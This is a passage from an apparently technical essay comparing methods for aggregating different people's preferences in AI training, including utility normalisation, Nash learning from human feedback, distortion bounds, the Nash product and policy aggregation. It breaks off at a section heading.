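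Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to rescale each person's utilities once, over all the options that might ever come up, weighted by how likely they are to come up. The unit then no longer depends on which options are being compared, and a decision can matter more to one person than to another. But one would have to know where each option lies in that distribution. They accept this because they want a criterion for the right decision, whether or not anyone can apply it. A developer needs a usable method and would probably rescale over the training prompts. If most of those are about programming, people will have equal influence over programming questions and very unequal influence over medical ones.

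Equal range also gives too much influence to people who see things in black and white. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mainly discuss moral theories rather than people, but the formulas are the same. In their example, Sophie gives 1% credence to a theory that forbids lying absolutely and 99% to a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Equal range makes a lie as bad on the first theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the second. Sophie must therefore not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in the absolute theory drops to 0.000001%. Likewise, a person who rates everything as either fine or unacceptable would outweigh one whose scale leaves room for catastrophes.

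Equal variance is less sensitive to a few extreme options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that it gives everyone an equal say, and they offer two ways of making this precise:

1. Treat Person 1's utilities of 10, 9 and 1 as a point in three-dimensional space. People who are indifferent between all the options lie on the line where the three coordinates are equal, and they have no influence on the sum. Distance from this line therefore measures influence, and ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Measuring distance by the largest coordinate difference instead leads back to equal range.
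2. Ask how much a person would gain on average, by their own lights, if the system gave them slightly more weight. Only equal variance makes this gain the same for everybody. If we count only how often the extra weight would change the decision, and ignore how much the change matters, we have to equalise the average gap between two options instead.

The case for equal variance is that it follows from what its proponents consider the most natural version of both arguments. One weakness is that the standard deviation depends on how often each option appears on the list. Suppose Carol rates options x, y and z at 4, 2 and 0, while Dan rates them at 3, 5 and 0. With equal variance, x beats y by 1.39 to 1.14. If the list instead contains four copies of x, Dan's standard deviation falls from 2.05 to 1.46 and Carol's only from 1.63 to 1.53. Dan's preferences then count for more, and y wins by 0.83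 to 0.77.

Paraphrases of a sampled response could therefore change the winner in RLHF, as they did under the Borda count. Equal range doesn't have this problem, since copies don't change anyone's best or worst option. The post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* compares methods using a list of axioms that includes indifference to such clones. A method that measures each person's best option against a random one has a similar problem. As *Best utility normalisation method to date?* points out, it is unclear whether "random" means random outputs or random outcomes, and if it means random outputs, an outcome that takes fewer characters to type is more likely.

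Giving people an equal say also needs a justification when their stakes differ. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that rescaling could be a claim about how strong people's preferences really are, a correction that keeps people with extreme preferences from dominating, or a convention for cases where there is no fact of the matter. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how strong preferences really are. Szabo and colleagues object that differences in magnitude are sometimes essential to a value, as with an absolute prohibition on torture, and cannot simply be "normalised away".

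The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that equal range is the only way to compare preferences and that it is unfair. He concluded that well-being cannot consist in satisfying preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, disputes that equal range is the only way, and the existence of another method, equal variance, supports her. But Hausman's charge of unfairness applies to equal variance too. If the only options are A, which would save Carol's life, and B, which would slightly improve Dan's commute, both methods treat Carol's and Dan's preferences as equally strong.

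### Noise and noticeable differences

A system that fits a Bradley-Terry model to each person with the noise scale set to 1 already assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Suppose Person 2 in the three-person example is so distracted that their noise scale is five times everyone else's. Their estimated utilities shrink to 0.2 for A, 2 for B and 0.6 for C. The sums become 12.2 for A, 12 for B and 11.6 for C, so A wins instead of B, although no one's true utilities have changed.

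Even if everybody were equally attentive, noise would depend on the question, so Whitfill and Slocum's objection about spelling mistakes and medical errors also applies to comparisons between people. If Carol cares mainly about spelling and Dan about medical safety, equalizing the noise gives their concerns roughly the same weight.

The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice, called a just noticeable difference, should count the same for everyone. We would then measure the gap between two options by counting the noticeable steps between them. Ng developed this idea from the 1970s on.

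This is closer to equal noise than it looks. Researchers often define a noticeable difference as one that a person detects in 75% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a gap of

$$s_i\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}\approx 1.1\,s_i,$$

so counting steps of this size amounts to dividing by the person's noise scale. What the proposal adds is a reason for doing so. If noise is the limit of what a person can feel, it may have some moral significance, whereas noise from a confusing interface has none.

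This method counts every noticeable difference equally, but people can notice a difference without caring much about it. A wine expert may distinguish a hundred grades of wine where a casual drinker distinguishes ten, but that doesn't mean good wine matters ten times as much to the expert. In AI training, the method would give experts more weight on their own subject. That might be welcome when judging whether a proof is correct, but it is hard to defend when judging what people want. Ng could reply that the relevant steps are in happiness, not in wine, and his 1997 paper argues for measuring happiness rather than preference. But people's choices between responses don't show how many steps of happiness separate the options.

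### Money

If an extra dollar is worth $\lambda_i$ units of utility to a person, the most they would pay to get option $x$ instead of $y$ is

$$\frac{u_i(x)-u_i(y)}{\lambda_i},$$

as long as the amount is small compared with their wealth. Adding up these amounts, as in cost-benefit analysis, gives person $i$ a weight of $1/\lambda_i$. Suppose utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling of wealth is worth the same. Then $\lambda_i$ is inversely proportional to the person's wealth, and their weight is proportional to it.

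If Person 3 is ten times as rich as the other two, the amounts the three would pay are proportional to 20, 10 and 100. These are the stretched numbers with which C wins. The method therefore gives Person 3's preferences ten times the weight of each other person's because Person 3 is richer.

We could correct this by multiplying each person's amounts by $\lambda_i$. But to know $\lambda_i$, we must know how much a dollar is worth to one person compared with another, and money was supposed to provide that comparison. The usual assumption is that $\lambda_i$ depends on wealth in the same way for everyone. Robbins said no evidence could support this convention, though he allowed that one might adopt it on moral grounds. It is also much easier to defend than weighting people by their wealth.

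Equal budgets of play money would remove the effect of wealth. Whitfill and Slocum describe their labellers' stated amounts as coming out of a fixed total budget for all prompts. A budget makes people set priorities, but someone with strong feelings about many prompts can spend only a little on each. Budgets therefore equalise something too, namely the total each person can spend.

Whitfill and Slocum then divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, so the final scale is closer to one that equalizes variance than to one that measures money. They take the smooth, single-peaked distribution of the rescaled amounts as a sign that combining labellers caused no problems overall. But rescaling gives every labeller's amounts the same spread, so the distribution could hardly show that a dollar was worth more to one labeller than to another.

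### Rating scales with shared anchors

The simplest method is to ask everyone to rate options on the same scale and treat the ratings as utilities. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) contains a typical version, from a study of how well language models match cultural values. To compare ratings from scales of different lengths, the researchers subtracted the lowest possible rating and divided by the difference between the highest and lowest possible ratings, so a 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.5.

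Another method treats the ends of the rating scale as the same for everyone. It resembles equal range, but equal range uses each person's own best and worst options instead. Somebody who rates everything between 4 and 6 out of 10 therefore keeps a narrow range, which is correct if they care little about the choice and wrong if they just avoid extreme answers. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right. If Carol uses the whole scale from 0 to 10 and Dan uses only 4 to 6 for the same differences in utility, Dan has a fifth of Carol's influence.

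Another problem is that, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, a rating of 1 out of 5 doesn't mean that something is a fifth as good as a 5. A developer can attach descriptions to the numbers, such as "as bad as breaking a leg" for 0, and ask people to compare each option with these anchors. This makes different people's ratings comparable only to the extent that the anchors are equally good or bad for everyone. A broken leg is worse for a dancer than for a translator, so a scale anchored to it will understate how much other things matter to the dancer.

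### A common unit outside everybody's preferences

Luce and Raiffa complained in 1957 that there seemed to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to compare their units of utility. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) works out what such a thing would have to be.

Let $\varphi_t(x)$ be the social state that results from adding $t$ units of some good to state $x$. The good can be a physical commodity or any systematic change to the state, provided that adding nothing changes nothing and that adding $t$ units and then $t'$ units is the same as adding $t+t'$ at once. The good is a unit for person $i$'s utility if

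$$u_i(\varphi_t(x)) = u_i(x)+t$$

for every state and every feasible amount. Caradonna and Raines call people's utilities comparable if one good is a unit for all of them.

Suppose everyone's utility is the number of litres of water they have plus some function of everything else. One unit of utility is then worth one litre to each person. Choosing water as the unit determines each person's utility function up to an added constant, so gains and losses can be compared between people, but levels can't.

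Caradonna and Raines provide a test for whether a common unit exists. Apart from some irregular cases, one exists exactly when, from every state, some small change raises everybody's utility at the same rate. The test can also be stated using the gradient $\nabla u_i(x)$, which lists how fast person $i$'s utility rises as each feature of the state $x$ increases. The equivalent condition is that, at every state, no weighted sum of people's gradients equals zero if the weights add up to 1, even when some weights are negative.

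The theory requires smooth utility functions on a continuous space of states, but we can apply it to the three-person example by considering lotteries over the policies. If the only outcomes are A, B and C, the test fails because no shift of probability among them is good for all three people. There is therefore no common unit, however we rescale their utilities.

Adding the fallback, which everyone rates at 0, changes this. Moving 18.6 percentage points of probability from the fallback to the other options (2.7 to A, 7.1 to B and 8.7 to C) raises everyone's expected utility by exactly 1. The original numbers are therefore comparable, and adding them up selects B.

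But the numbers with Person 3's utilities multiplied by 10 also pass the test. Their unit is a shift of probability almost entirely to B, which Person 3 barely wants. Treating this shift as an equal gain for everyone makes Person 3's other gains look large, so C wins. Using money as the unit gives the rich extra weight for the same reason, since they barely notice a dollar.

With three people and four outcomes, every set of positive weights corresponds to some unit, so requiring comparability doesn't narrow the choice of weights. The requirement is more restrictive in a large population. A shift of probability among four outcomes has only three independent numbers, and in a population of millions these determine everyone's weight, so a developer couldn't set each person's weight separately.

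### From a common unit to a sum

Caradonna and Raines prove that if utilities are comparable in the sense they define, a planner must rank options by the sum of utilities. They quote Arrow, who said he had "no objection to adding them up if there's something to add". Their theorem uses the conditions of d'Aspremont and Gevers's 1977 theorem on unit comparability, applied to a smaller domain. Their new contribution is a justification for comparable units, which the earlier theorem assumed.

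The theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's. Its version of IIA applies to utilities that have already been measured in the common unit. To measure the gap between $x$ and $y$, we must find out how much of the good would make up for getting $x$ instead of $y$, which is information about other states that Arrow's original condition would exclude.

For people who maximise expected utility, three well-known rules differ only in the unit they use. If the prizes are sums of money, everybody agrees which is best and which is worst.

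- If the unit is a fixed shift of probability from some prizes to others that everybody welcomes, the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum. The direction of the shift determines the weights.
- If the shift is from the worst prize to the best, everyone's utilities have the same range. This is relative utilitarianism, the sum after equal-range rescaling.
- If the unit multiplies the probability of every prize except the worst by a fixed factor $e$, it also multiplies each person's expected utility, measured from the worst prize, by $e$. The logarithm of that utility then rises by 1. Adding up the logarithms gives the Nash rule, which ranks options by the product of utilities.

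If the population is varied enough, these units and mixtures of them are the only ones possible. An argument for one of these rules over another is therefore an argument about which change in the probabilities should count as an equal gain for everyone.

A tax example shows that money can fail the test. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their incomes on good 1. The government can raise the same revenue by making either good 1 or good 2 more expensive. Economists often measure each household's welfare by the money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is. By this measure, the government should choose good 2, because raising its price costs the households 1.31 in total, compared with 1.55 for good 1. But these totals add up money measures that have no common unit.

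Their logarithms do, and the unit is an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes. The losses are then 0.65 for good 1 and 0.88 for good 2, which reverses the decision. The money measure favoured the household with the highest income, which buys mostly good 1. Caradonna and Raines call the sum of the money measures incoherent. It is by their definition, but the percentage unit contains a moral judgment too, since it makes a 1% rise in consumption worth the same to the rich and the poor.

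Caradonna and Raines state explicitly that they do not claim to measure what people feel. Under their definition, if two people have identical preferences, a common unit forces their utility functions to be the same up to a constant. So if Carol and Dan want exactly the same things, but Dan suffers twice as much without them, no comparable profile can record the difference. The theory gives conditions under which a planner can consistently treat numbers as if they were in one unit. If several units are possible, Caradonna and Raines say that the choice must rest on economic or moral considerations.

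### When exaggeration pays

All of these methods also have the problem that people can gain by misreporting if they know how the system will use their answers. In the three-person example, honest answers lead to policy B, which is Person 3's least favourite. Person 3 can get a better result by misreporting, whichever method the system uses.

| Rule | Person 3 reports for A, B, C | Winner | Person 3's true utility |
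|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three below, honest report | 2, 1, 10 | B | 1 |
| Sum without rescaling | 20, 10, 100 | C | 10 |
| Sum after equal range | 10, 0, 10 | A | 2 |
| Sum after equal variance | 10, 0, 5 | A | 2 |

Without rescaling, the person who reports the largest numbers has the most influence on the result. Rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range limits this, but people can still exaggerate by placing every option at the top or bottom of the scale. If they don't know how others will answer, their best strategy is to give the maximum to every option they consider better than average and the minimum to the rest, so the method becomes approval voting.

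Equal variance discourages exaggeration, because widening one gap means narrowing others. Someone who has no idea which options are close to winning does best to report honestly. But Person 3 can guess that C will lose, so they can use all their influence to help A beat B, though this means pretending to be lukewarm about C.

Suppose a procedure for combining people's reports doesn't use chance, can lead to at least three outcomes, and has no dictator. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if people may have any preferences over the outcomes, then in some cases somebody's best report depends on what the others report. The theorem covers rankings, ratings and anything else the procedure might ask for, so a better formula can't completely eliminate strategic reporting. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post, similarly claims that, apart from dictatorship, no rescaling method that leads to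 Pareto-optimal choices is independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying.

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Voting* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a voting system that equalises everyone's inputs. It claims that the system satisfies Arrow's conditions and deals with insincere voting. If equalising means rescaling utilities over the options on the ballot, the example in which we dropped C contradicts the claim about Arrow. Gibbard's theorem rules out a complete solution to insincere voting unless the system uses chance or restricts which preferences people may have.

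Payments are one such restriction, because they assume that everybody wants to keep their money. In a scheme developed by William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, each person pays the amount by which their report reduces everyone else's total utility. Suppose the utilities in the example are in dollars. If Person 3 is honest, B wins and Person 3 pays nothing. If Person 3 multiplies their numbers by 10, C wins and the other two people's total falls from $19 to $4, so Person 3 pays $15 for a policy that is worth only $9 more to them than B. Lying no longer helps, but the scheme measures utility in dollars and so gives the rich more influence.

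*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening et al., 2025) studies the same problem in RLHF and shows that a single strategic annotator can push existing training methods arbitrarily far from what is best for the group. It also proves that any method that removes the incentive to lie must, in the worst case, perform $k$ times worse than the best policy, where $k$ is the number of annotators. The paper's method uses the median of the annotators' estimated rewards, since making an extreme estimate more extreme doesn't change the median. Under certain assumptions about the data, this method nearly removes the incentive to lie and approaches the best policy as the numbers of annotators and samples increase.

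If a system infers the strength of preferences from the noise in annotators' comparisons, annotators can exaggerate how much they care by never contradicting themselves, even though they can't state how strongly they feel. The Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly consistent answers best when the utility gaps are infinite, so without a limit on the estimates, the most consistent annotator would determine the aggregate result.

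## Aggregation without interpersonal comparison

Every way of putting different people's utilities on one scale assumes that some quantity is equal between them, which data on their choices can't confirm. A developer might therefore prefer a rule that needs no common scale. If some such rule is acceptable, the argument for comparable utilities fails at its last step. Arrow's and Sen's theorems show that any such rule must break one of Arrow's conditions, unless it changes the problem. So we have to ask which condition it breaks and what the system still needs to learn.

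### Rankings and lotteries

The Borda count gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It needs only rankings or pooled win rates, but the result depends on which options people compared. Majority voting gives up unrestricted domain, since it works if everyone's preferences fit on a single line, such as from least to most cautious. The system must learn each person's favourite point on the line, and the developer needs reason to believe the line exists.

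The maximal lotteries rule deals with majority cycles by choosing at random. Halpern and colleagues credit Kreweras with introducing it and Fishburn with developing it. The rule is based on a game in which two players each name an option and the population votes between the two. The winner gains points equal to the margin of victory, and the loser loses the same number. In a cycle, an opponent can always beat a player who names the same option every time. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for naming options that doesn't lose on average to any opponent.

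In Mishra's profile, A beats B by 10 percentage points, B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 40. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 50%, B 40% and C 10%. Against an opponent who always names A, naming B loses 10 points 40% of the time and naming C wins 40 points 10% of the time, so the average result is zero. The average is also zero against an opponent who always names B or always names C. In the three-person example, all three margins are equal and each policy gets a probability of one third.

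If one option beats every other by majority vote, the maximal lottery always selects it. This protects against the paraphrases that upset the Borda count. In the example with five annotators, the lottery chooses A, which beats both B and its paraphrase B′ by three votes to two. Exact copies of an option never change the outcome, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can, however close they are. If everybody slightly prefers a corrected version of B, all of B's probability moves to the corrected version.

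Maximal lotteries give up the social ordering condition. In Mishra's profile, the rule chooses A with probability 50% and B with probability 40% when A, B and C are available, but it chooses A with certainty when C is removed. No single ordering of the options explains both choices. The rule still uses only people's preferences among the available options, so it keeps the most useful part of IIA.

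Whether randomising is acceptable depends on the decision. A chatbot already samples its responses, so a lottery over them suits it, though two users who ask the same question may get conflicting answers. If the system must adopt one policy for everybody, the lottery gives each person a fair chance beforehand but still leaves somebody with their worst policy.

### Nash learning from human feedback

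Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), proposed by Munos and others, applies the same idea to training language models. Instead of fitting a reward to each response, it works with the pairwise preferences directly. For two models $\pi$ and $\pi'$, let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that a random annotator prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Training looks for

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

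A model wins half of its comparisons with a copy of itself, so no model can guarantee a win rate above 50% against every model. The solution, $\pi^*$, wins at least half of its comparisons with any other model.

For a short list of responses, a computer can find the solution by linear programming. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so developers train it by self-play against its own earlier versions. They also penalise both players for moving away from the original model, as in standard RLHF. They usually measure this movement by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new model's response probabilities depart from the original model's.

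NLHF needs only pooled win rates from value learning, so the developer doesn't have to know who gave which answer. But win rates can be a poor guide to total utility. With a noise scale of 1, the three people in our example choose B over A 51.3% of the time and B over C 66.6% of the time, so NLHF always selects B, which also has the highest total utility. If Person 3 really cares ten times as much, the cycle returns and NLHF selects A 45% of the time, B 34% and C only 21%, although C's total utility is now more than three times as high as that of A or B.

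### What the missing information can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average utility, and one with a distortion of 5 may achieve only a fifth of it.

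With noiseless rankings, the guarantees are poor. Worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of options, even if the rule uses chance and everyone's utilities are normalised. The Borda count has infinite distortion. Gölz and colleagues get much better bounds by assuming that people make mistakes. In their model, everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person compares responses according to a Bradley-Terry model with the same $\beta$. They call $\beta$ the temperature, although a higher value means less noise. At $\beta = 10$, a person chooses the better option 73% of the time if the utility gap is 0.1, and nearly always if it is 1.

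The bound for NLHF has a short proof.

1. The NLHF model wins at least half of its comparisons with any permitted model. This includes the one with the highest average utility, which we call $U^*$.
2. The logistic curve is steepest where two options are equally good and flattens from there. For utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, this gives

$$\sigma(\beta(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \le \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u - \left(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\right)v.$$

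3. The right-hand side is linear, so we can average it over people and responses. The left-hand side averages to at least zero, by step 1. If NLHF delivers an average utility of $U$, it follows that

$$\frac{U^*}{U} \le \frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

For large $\beta$, this is about half of $\beta$. Standard RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO) have the same distortion. Without a limit on how far the model may move, it is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and at most the square of the NLHF bound.

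| $\beta$ | Bound for NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO, no limit on movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees weaken as people become more consistent, because mistakes are the only evidence of how strongly people feel.

No method can beat the NLHF bound if each person answers only one question. To see why, suppose that $\beta = 10$ and that 4.8% of people get a utility of 1 from response $a$ and nothing from any other response. The rest get 0.01 from every response except $a$, which gives them nothing. The small group almost always chooses $a$, and the large group chooses against it slightly more often than not, so every win rate is 50%. The average utility of $a$ is five times that of any other response, but the data don't distinguish it from the others. With many responses to choose from, a method will almost certainly choose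 a different one.

If each person answers several questions, a method could look for the few who consistently favour $a$. Even then, the lower bound applies to rules, such as the Borda count and maximal lotteries, that give little probability to an option that loses every majority vote. To do better, a developer has to record which answers came from the same person and use a rule that can override majorities.

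### When the model has to stay close to its starting point

RLHF does far worse once training limits how far the model may move from where it started. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially in $\beta$. Their construction uses three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and we can fill in numbers for $\beta = 10$. Two people in 10,000 get a utility of 1 from $b$ and nothing from $a$ or $c$. Everyone else gets 1 from $c$, 0.1 from $a$ and nothing from $b$. Both $a$ and $b$ nearly always lose to $c$, but $b$ beats it in 0.025% of comparisons and $a$ in only 0.022%. If almost all comparisons involve $c$, the reward model ranks $b$ above $a$.

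This would be harmless if the system could choose $c$. But if the original model hardly ever produces $c$, and the limit on movement keeps it that way, training shifts probability from $a$ to $b$, whose average utility is about 500 times lower. NLHF avoids the mistake because it compares $a$ with $b$ directly, and people prefer $a$ to $b$ 73% of the time.

The example is extreme because, with these numbers, $c$ has to appear in comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as $a$ or $b$, while the original model almost never produces it. In practice, developers often sample the responses for comparison from a model close to the one they train. Gölz and colleagues don't establish how bad RLHF can be when the two models match, and give only the lower bound of about $\beta$.

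If the two responses in a comparison aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound for a given $\beta$. This matters for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' choices between two anonymous answers. It fits the same Bradley-Terry model as RLHF and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. The top model on such a leaderboard could therefore be much less useful on average than one below it, though Gölz and colleagues don't show that this has happened.

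NLHF never compares utilities between people, but distortion is a ratio of average utilities, and an average is meaningless unless the utilities are comparable. A distortion result therefore doesn't show that an AI system can do without comparable utilities. In the three-person example without noise, the equal lottery has an expected total of 15.7 and B has 20, a ratio of 1.28. Multiplying Person 3's utilities by 10 leaves the lottery unchanged but raises the ratio to 1.90. The ratio also depends on where zero is set. Adding 30 to every original utility reduces it to 1.04.

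The assumption of equal noise is less of a problem. If people's $\beta$ varied between 5 and 10, the same proof would still give a bound of 5.07. The bounds depend mainly on the assumption that 0 and 1 mean the same for everybody, so they are useful to someone who thinks that comparisons between people have answers the system can't observe. For them, distortion is the loss from not measuring those answers. Someone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless can still prefer NLHF for how it treats cycles and copies, but not for its low distortion.

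### One guarantee for every group

A policy can have low distortion for the whole population and still give a very bad result for some part of it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the NLHF bound to groups. They start from the fact that a chatbot with user accounts has some information about each user and can give different users different responses. If half the users get a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from another, and the reverse holds for the other half, every lottery that ignores the difference has an average utility of 1/2, while a system that can tell the users apart achieves 1.

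If groups don't overlap, the developer can run NLHF on each. But a user may be a nurse, a Spanish speaker and a beginner, and all three groups must share one response. Treating every combination of $K$ characteristics as its own group can create $2^K$ learning problems with hardly any data for each. GLHF, the algorithm of Brodkey and colleagues, instead keeps a lottery for every group. When a user arrives, it combines the lotteries of that user's groups, then updates them all from a single comparison. The result is one model against which, within each group, no fixed lottery wins by much on average. The proof for NLHF then applies to each group separately, with that group's own best lottery as the standard. The number of users needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

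This guarantee is still about $\beta/2$ in the worst case, and Brodkey and colleagues show that nobody can improve on it if group membership gives no information about preferences. When almost all members of a group share a favourite response that the system is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. The benefit therefore depends on how well the developer chooses the groups.

One experiment used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and held-back ratings for measuring the result. Distortion in the worst group averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with NLHF. The improvement is substantial, but the test counts a point on one person's rating scale as equal to a point on another's. GLHF also can't help with a choice like the one among A, B and C, where everyone must live under the same policy.

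### A fallback instead of a common unit

Suppose the system has learned each person's cardinal utilities on a private scale, including how they rate what happens if the group adopts no policy. It can then rank policies by the Nash product, which multiplies together people's gains over this fallback. Caradonna and Raines derive the same rule from one choice of unit, but a developer can calculate the product without deciding how much one person's unit is worth relative to another's.

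| | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities, fallback 0 for everybody | 20 | 90 | 30 | B, C, A |
| Person 3's numbers multiplied by 10 | 200 | 900 | 300 | B, C, A |
| Person 3's fallback raised from 0 to 0.9 | 11 | 9 | 27.3 | C, A, B |

B still wins when Person 3's numbers are ten times as large. This is an advantage if the larger numbers are an accident of measurement, but a drawback if Person 3 really cares ten times as much.

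The Nash product violates IIA because its comparison of A with B depends on a third option, the fallback. The violation is narrow because the fallback is fixed and no other option affects the comparison. Adding or removing policy D therefore can't change the order of the other policies, although it did when we rescaled everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1.

Value learning must record more than each person's ranking of the options, but it doesn't have to compare one person's values with another's. For Person 3, it is enough to know that B is as good as a 10% chance of C and a 90% chance of the fallback, and that A is as good as a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of the fallback. We can learn this by asking Person 3 about lotteries, if their preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

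The result is very sensitive to the fallback, though. With a fallback of 0.9, Person 3 gains only 0.1 from B, and the product for B falls from 90 to 9. Any fallback above about 0.69 makes C win. Person 3 values B and C the same as before, but has less to lose if the group fails to agree. In a negotiation, this is bargaining power, and it may come from wealth or from having caused the problem. The sensitivity also gives people a reason to exaggerate how good their fallback is.

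For an AI system that serves millions, the fallback may be unclear. It could be the world without the system, the system's previous version or a refusal to answer. If somebody prefers the fallback to a policy, their gain is negative and the product of people's gains is no longer a sensible score. The usual solution is to consider only policies that everyone likes at least as much as the fallback, but in a large population there may be none.

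If the system may also choose lotteries, it maximizes the product by choosing B with a probability of about 66% and C with 34%. The expected utilities are then 6.3, 7.6 and 4.1, and their product is 194, more than twice that of B alone. Person 3's expected gain is now 4.1 instead of 1. But the rule now ranks a lottery above both of its possible outcomes, which Harsanyi's premises rule out.

### Ranking behaviour by volume

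In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) use neither a common unit nor a fallback. They consider a system that acts over many steps and serves people with different reward functions. They reject the sum of rewards and the Nash product because these depend on arbitrary numbers, but this objection applies to the Nash product only if nothing fixes the zero point.

"Policy Aggregation" adapts voting rules to systems that have too many possible ways of behaving for anyone to rank. It describes each way of behaving by how often the system takes each action in each state. All the achievable combinations of these frequencies form a convex body with flat sides. A person's expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so everything the person likes less than a given behaviour lies on one side of a flat cut through the body. The share of the body's volume on that side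 serves as the behaviour's rank. A share of 0.8 means that the person prefers this behaviour to 80% of all achievable behaviours. Multiplying all of a person's rewards by 10 doesn't move the cut, so the method doesn't require different people's rewards to be on a common scale.

In the three-person example, the achievable behaviours are the lotteries over A, B and C, which form a triangle with a policy at each corner. Person 1 prefers B to 8/9 of the triangle, Person 2 prefers it to all the rest, and Person 3 prefers it to none. A version of the Borda count adds up these shares. With three options, the shares at the corners equal the utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so B is again the best of the three corners.

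Another of their rules makes the smallest share as large as possible. Here it chooses A with a probability of 39.1%, B with 31.5% and C with 29.4%, and every person prefers this lottery to about 51% of the triangle. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some behaviour always gives everyone a share of at least $1/e$, or about 37%. The proof uses the body's centre of mass, since any flat cut through it leaves at least that much of the volume on each side. The rule doesn't simply choose the centre, which would be a poor choice because it doesn't depend on what people want. They also adapt a rule that gives every coalition a veto in proportion to its size. Under that rule, if 60% of the people all prefer certain behaviours to the chosen one, those behaviours make up at most 40% of the achievable ones.

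To test the rules, they simulated a system that could inspect one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, with the size of each person's penalties drawn at random. Inequality, measured by the Gini index (0 when everyone does equally well), was 0.44 for the sum of rewards, 0.29 for a rule that put the worst-off person first and 0.02 for the rule that maximised the smallest share.

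This result is less impressive than it seems, because Alamdari and colleagues calculated the index after rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1. That treats the random differences in scale as meaningless, so a rule that ignores scale will naturally do well on it. If the larger penalties represented people who would suffer more from an accident, it would be right for the sum to favour them.

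Ranking by volume violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because a behaviour's share depends on everything else the system could do. The share also depends on how the developer describes the options. Adding an exact copy of C to the three-person example raises the share of lotteries that Person 1 likes less than B from 89% to 99%, because more of the possible lotteries now lead mostly to C. The choice of description can therefore affect the result, much as the choice of unit does in other methods.

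The method needs each person's reward function on a private scale, including how they feel about things the system will never do. Alamdari and colleagues assume that one can recover this function accurately from behaviour. But demonstrations often don't show how a person ranks the options they never choose, and the volumes depend on that ranking. Many system behaviours can also satisfy the same guarantee. Alamdari and colleagues propose choosing the one with the highest total reward, but that total depends on how different people's scales compare.

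### A separate world for each person

The rules so far all assume that people must share an outcome. Yampolskiy instead proposes that a superintelligent system give each person a simulated universe that adapts to that person's values, so nobody would have to compromise. The other inhabitants would be simulated characters without minds. Two people could choose to share a universe if they found values acceptable to both, and separate again later.

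The proposal gives up Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain. If everyone cares only about their own universe, giving each person their favourite is best for all, so the Pareto condition is enough to select that outcome. Value learning then only has to identify each person's favourite universe.

People's preferences often concern others, however. A parent may want their real child to be safe, and someone who wants to live with a particular person will not accept a mindless imitation. Yampolskiy claims his proposal is superior only for people who do not want others to have less well aligned worlds, and he admits that those with extreme preferences might try to sabotage the simulations. Even without malice, people who share a universe still need their values aggregated on a small scale, and they can separate if that fails.

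All the universes also have to run on the same physical resources. Yampolskiy mentions an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of them, but lists resource allocation as an open concern. If resources are scarce, maximising total utility requires knowing who would gain more from an extra unit of computing power. Giving everyone an equal share avoids this comparison, and would still avoid it if people could then trade. But if Carol wants to explore a galaxy and Dan is happy in a cabin, equal shares may leave Carol frustrated while Dan has more than he can use. Judging whether that is unfair requires comparing their lives.

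Personalised chatbots already implement a modest version of the idea. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that represent all users' reward functions in a shared low-dimensional space, so that a few answers from each user are enough to locate them in it. They also note the worry that a system fitted to one person will narrow the information that person sees and reinforce their existing views. Some of a chatbot's responses also affect people other than the user, so somebody still has to decide what it may do for one person when doing so harms another.

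### Norms that people agree on

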